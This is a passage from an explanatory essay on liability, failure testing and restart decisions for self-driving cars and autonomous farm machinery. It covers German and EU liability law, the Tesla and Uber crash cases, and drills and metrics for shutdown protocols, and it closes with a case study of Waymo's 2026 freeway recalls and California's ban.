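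Germany also gives priority to compensating the victim, but through the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner. The keeper is liable even without fault. Liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million when an automated driving function caused the harm, twice the usual limit. The law presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. A level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over without delay when requested or when obvious circumstances require it. For cars with no driver, Germany requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely, and the keeper must insure that person's liability as well.

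In Germany, the car-sharing company would therefore pay first, through its insurer, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This works well for the motorcyclist but less well for a small company that has to prove a defect in software it has never seen.

### Suing the manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove such a defect. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

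Only people who suffer harm can claim under the directive, so it would help the motorcyclist more than the car-sharing company. The directive also excludes damage to property that someone uses only for professional purposes. If a bad update stops a barn's fans, an injured worker can claim under the directive, but the farmer can't claim for the dead pigs. The farmer has to rely on the contract with the manufacturer, which the manufacturer probably wrote.

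American law leaves more to juries. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ruled on a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

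The Miami verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver has overridden part of the system and was plainly careless. It doesn't establish a general rule, because two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. The manufacturer's share of the fault ought to be larger at level 3, where it tells drivers they may look away.

### The farmer's share

A farmer can be keeper, fleet operator, remote supervisor and employer at once. Suppose a driverless tractor stops for a worker, and the farmer restarts it remotely without watching the video. If the tractor then hits the worker, the farmer is at fault for the restart. The manufacturer may also be at fault for letting someone restart the tractor without checking the ground in front of it.

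In most American states, an injured worker who has workers' compensation can't sue the employer for negligence but can sue the tractor's manufacturer. The manufacturer will then point to the farmer's restart and probably to its own manual, which is likely to tell farmers to keep people out of the field. This is another reason to be wary of the rule manufacturers proposed in 2018. If following the manual is the legal test, a manufacturer can shift the blame to the farmer at almost no cost by printing a warning that no working farm can obey.

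A heavy field robot can kill at 10 km/h, but Germany's strict liability for vehicle keepers generally doesn't apply to vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, apart from approved autonomous road vehicles in autonomous operation. Many people injured by a field robot would therefore have to prove that the farmer was careless or that the robot was defective.

Farmers can partly protect themselves before they buy. The contract should specify who pays for animals or crops lost to a faulty update, and who may see the machine's logs after an accident. Without the logs, a farmer may be unable to show that an alert never arrived.

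### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

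The best-known case of this kind is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and that system wasn't designed to warn the test driver of an emergency in time. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

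Vasquez was still partly responsible, however, because her job was to watch the road. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. If test drivers could not be held responsible, companies would find it harder to insist that they pay attention, and pedestrians would be less safe.

This reply justifies holding the driver responsible, but not solely responsible. Uber put one person in the car to do a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and it had weak checks on whether they did it. The Miami jury's division of fault is a better model than the outcome in Tempe, because the jury held the careless driver mainly responsible without excusing the company that designed the system.

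Whether blame is fair depends largely on what the person could have done in the time available. Someone who receives control one second before a crash has no real choice. A remote operator who approves a path after ten seconds with a blurred image has more choice, unless the employer penalises slow answers. A farmer who restarts a tractor without looking could have taken as long as they wanted to check, and should be held responsible.

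## Testing the protocol and deciding when automation may resume

Most parts of a shutdown protocol do nothing until something goes wrong. A barn's backup thermostat may not start a fan for years, and a tractor's monitor may never have to override the driving software. Farmers and fleet operators can't tell from ordinary work whether these parts function, so they have to cause failures on purpose, in conditions where nobody can get hurt.

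### Causing failures on purpose

In a fault-injection test, a tester deliberately creates a fault and records what the machine does. On a tractor, the tester might smear mud on a camera, freeze the driving computer or unplug the monitor, with an empty field ahead. In a barn, the tester can feed the controller a false temperature on a mild day while a colleague stands by the fan switches.

UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 cars, requires the approval authority to simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system, but it rules out checks of several failures at once. Manufacturers should test combined failures themselves, because faults often occur together. For example, a power cut that stops a barn's fans can also shut down the router that carries the alarm.

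Testers should cut the data link at the worst moment, such as when a remotely driven car is halfway through a lane change on a test track. They should also test the link with delayed messages. If every message arrives two seconds late, the software may not register the link as lost, and the car would keep following outdated commands.

Test figures show whether a machine detects people. Part 4 of ISO's farm standard covers verification and validation. The 2024 final draft has about four pages of principles and about 25 pages of example test procedures. Other annexes cover test objects, the physical properties of people and objects, and the effects of the environment. The example procedures and the other annexes are all optional, so a buyer should ask which procedures the manufacturer used.

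A dummy has to resemble a person in whatever way the sensor detects people, so a cold one is a poor test of a thermal camera. The tester should place it where the machine is most likely to miss it, such as crouching in the crop with the sun behind it. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer can foresee, so the tests should include a farmer who cleans only one of the cameras or fits a wider tool than the machine is set up for.

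For cars, the track tests in UN Regulation 157 include a pedestrian dummy that stands in the lane and one that crosses it at 5 km/h. A robotaxi company also needs to test lane closures, including some with cones missing or knocked out of line.

### Timing the people

A person has effective control once the machine has responded correctly to something they did. In a barn, this happens when the fans start turning again. Stopping the clock when the farmer answers the phone will make the return to human control seem much faster than it was.

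Drills should be unannounced, because people who expect an alarm stay near the phone. A farm manager could hold one at 3 am on a public holiday, as long as someone who knows about the drill stays beside the equipment in case of a real emergency. A taxi company could add 100 simulated requests to its queue at once while a fire dispatcher calls the emergency line.

Outsiders can often measure a company's response times better than the company can. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the December 2025 blackout and spent nearly three hours on the phone, an average of about six minutes per call. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call for support. A drill with local police would show whether the official procedure works better than knocking on the window.

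Drills are better at finding weaknesses than at proving reliability. After a farm passes ten in a row, its operators can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about one in four drills. The slowest drill also matters more than the average. If nine drills take 15 minutes and one takes an hour because nobody can find the key to the switch room, the average is under 20 minutes. That is well within the 30 minutes that pigs may survive without ventilation, but they would have died if the hour-long delay had happened in a real ventilation failure.

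### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | Events that should have caused a stop but didn't, divided by all such events | The machine's log has no entry for a hazard it never detected |
| False stops | Unwarranted stops per hour or mile | A low figure may mean that the thresholds are too high |
| Time to safe state | From the hazard's appearance until the machine and its tool are safe | Starting the clock at detection leaves out late detection |
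| Time to human control | From the alert until the machine responds correctly to the person | An answered call is not control |
| Share of stops in a bad place | Stops in live lanes, on rail crossings or across emergency routes, divided by all stops | One blocked ambulance can matter more than 100 brief stops |

Missed triggers are the hardest to count in service. A taxi company can find some of them by comparing its cars' routes with the road authority's list of closures. In a staged test, the tester knows how many hazards there were and can count every miss.

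### What a restart needs

A safe restart depends on finding the cause of the failure. If the cause remains unknown, the machine should stay out of the conditions in which it failed.

Engineers can then test the fix on the case that failed by replaying the recorded sensor data through the new software to see whether it now detects the worker or the closed lane. Replay becomes less reliable once the new software behaves differently from the old. If it brakes earlier, the rest of the recorded data no longer matches the vehicle's position, so the engineers need a simulation or a staged repeat. They should also vary the case, for example by moving the cones or changing the light, because a fix may work only for the exact scene that prompted it.

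Automation should first resume with limits, but the machine must still encounter the hazard. A taxi that returns to freeways only by day may meet few of the closures that crews set up at night, and running a tractor in an empty field would repeat the flaw in Monarch's trial. It is better to run only a few machines in the difficult conditions, with someone ready to take over.

The threshold should then be stricter for a time, because a repeat soon after a fix is strong evidence that the fix has failed. Suppose an operator is 80% sure that a fix has worked, and expects the fault to recur about once every ten months if it has and about once a month if it hasn't. One or more repeats in the first month would cut the operator's confidence from 80% to 38%. The stricter threshold should last until the machine has met the hazard a set number of times, since three months without a repeat may mean only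 that it rarely met the hazard.

### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

Waymo stopped and restarted freeway driving in 2026, then had to stop again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives the dates up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the count for the autumn.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six Waymos drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
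| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software |
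| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The press reported Waymo's return to freeways a month after it began. Holt (2026) covered it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September, according to CBS News.

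The recall report says the spring incidents may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These are different faults, since a car can recognise a closed lane and still enter it. The update addressed both and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

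Remote operators can help a car leave a construction zone but will rarely keep it from entering one. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge points to the delay in the remote connection at freeway speeds. A car at 70 mph also travels more than 300 metres if an operator takes ten seconds to study the scene.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass the Highway Patrol and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

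California found an "imminent hazard" in its order, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the order restricts both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway tests with staff at the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

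Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the fix. The second followed a collision and concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. On 30 November, Waymo's driverless service was still off the freeways.

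### Did the safeguards work?

The favourable reading is that Waymo paused voluntarily in May, California stepped in when the problem returned, and nobody was hurt in a closed lane. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed California's order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said in the same report that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

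On the other reading, Waymo accepted its fix too soon. California's DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo has had the same trouble with other faults. In December 2025 it recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it was in place. A recall letter from NHTSA (2026) shows that all cars affected by a flooding fault had received tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim remedy by 20 April, but Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas the next month.

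The second reading fits the record better. Waymo's cars had gone into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times before the November order, and the lack of injuries is weak evidence about the danger. Even if each of the 11 autumn incidents had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would have been a 5% chance of no collisions.

Waymo could also have stopped earlier. If the eight incidents up to 6 November include the three on Route 101, as seems likely, five came before them. Waymo is not publicly known to have restricted freeway driving after any of those five. A rule ending freeway driving after the first repeat would probably have prevented most of the other ten.

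Waymo's overall safety figures don't show whether its cars can safely return to freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the order alongside the company's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even a benchmark that included freeways would barely reflect this fault.

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still put road workers in serious danger. If Waymo had kept up its spring pace, it would have driven about 13.5 million miles in California between 1 October and 9 November. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 51 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about nine for Waymo, or 82% fewer. If one closed-lane incident in 20 injured someone (an invented figure), the 11 incidents would have added about half a crash, and Waymo would still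 have had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### What would have justified the July return

Waymo should have started its case for returning to freeways by explaining each of the 13 spring incidents, then testing the new software on replays and staged repeats of the closures. It may have done all this, but the recall report describes the changes without giving test results. Only 17 days passed between the decision to recall and the first return to freeways.

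Waymo should next have tested its cars at real closures, with a safety driver at the wheel. Suppose it wanted to show that its cars would enter fewer than one closure in 5,000. By the rule of three, it would need 15,000 passes without an error. If 50 cars each passed ten closures a night, that would take 30 nights.

However, the passes would not be independent, because a layout that confuses one Waymo will probably confuse the next, as the seven cars on 18 May suggest. If the 15,000 passes covered only 300 different closures, they would be much weaker evidence, showing only that no more than about one layout in 100 causes trouble. Waymo would need to add staged and simulated layouts and keep the stricter threshold after automation resumes.

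Someone outside Waymo should also have checked the results. The company has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways. Koopman says freeway access matters greatly for airport trips, which he considers a huge part of the market. The recall report mentions only Waymo's own safety committee and board in the decisions. In November, California took over the decision for its own freeways. According to CBS News, the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has published no pass mark, so the public won't be able to tell whether it has lowered its standard.

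### A tractor after a near miss

Suppose a driverless tractor rounds the end of a vine row and a worker kneeling to fix a wire has to jump out of the way. The tractor stops a few feet further on. The farmer should leave it there, photograph the scene, and copy the log before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart could overwrite the log.

A dealer's technician or another trained person should then inspect the tractor. The farmer shouldn't be the only judge, because they have a field to finish. The inspector checks whether the cameras are clean and correctly aimed, whether the tool blocks their view, and how quickly the brakes respond.

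The manufacturer replays the images together with the tractor's speed, its distance estimates and the times of detection, stop command and braking. If the software never detected the worker, every tractor with that version needs a fix. If the software detected the worker in time but the tractor braked late, this tractor's brakes may be worn. If the worker came into view too late for any software to help, the tractor has to drive more slowly at the ends of rows.

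Before the tractor works near people again, someone should place a kneeling dummy at the same spot in the same light, then repeat the test with the dummy in other positions. The inspector signs off on the machine's condition, and the manufacturer signs off on the software. The farmer signs last, to approve the restart and its limits. For example, during the first 50 hours an observer with a radio stop could watch the tractor, and one more near miss would end driverless work until the manufacturer had investigated again.

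The worker who had to jump should watch the dummy test, because they know best where they were kneeling and can point out if the dummy is in an easier place.
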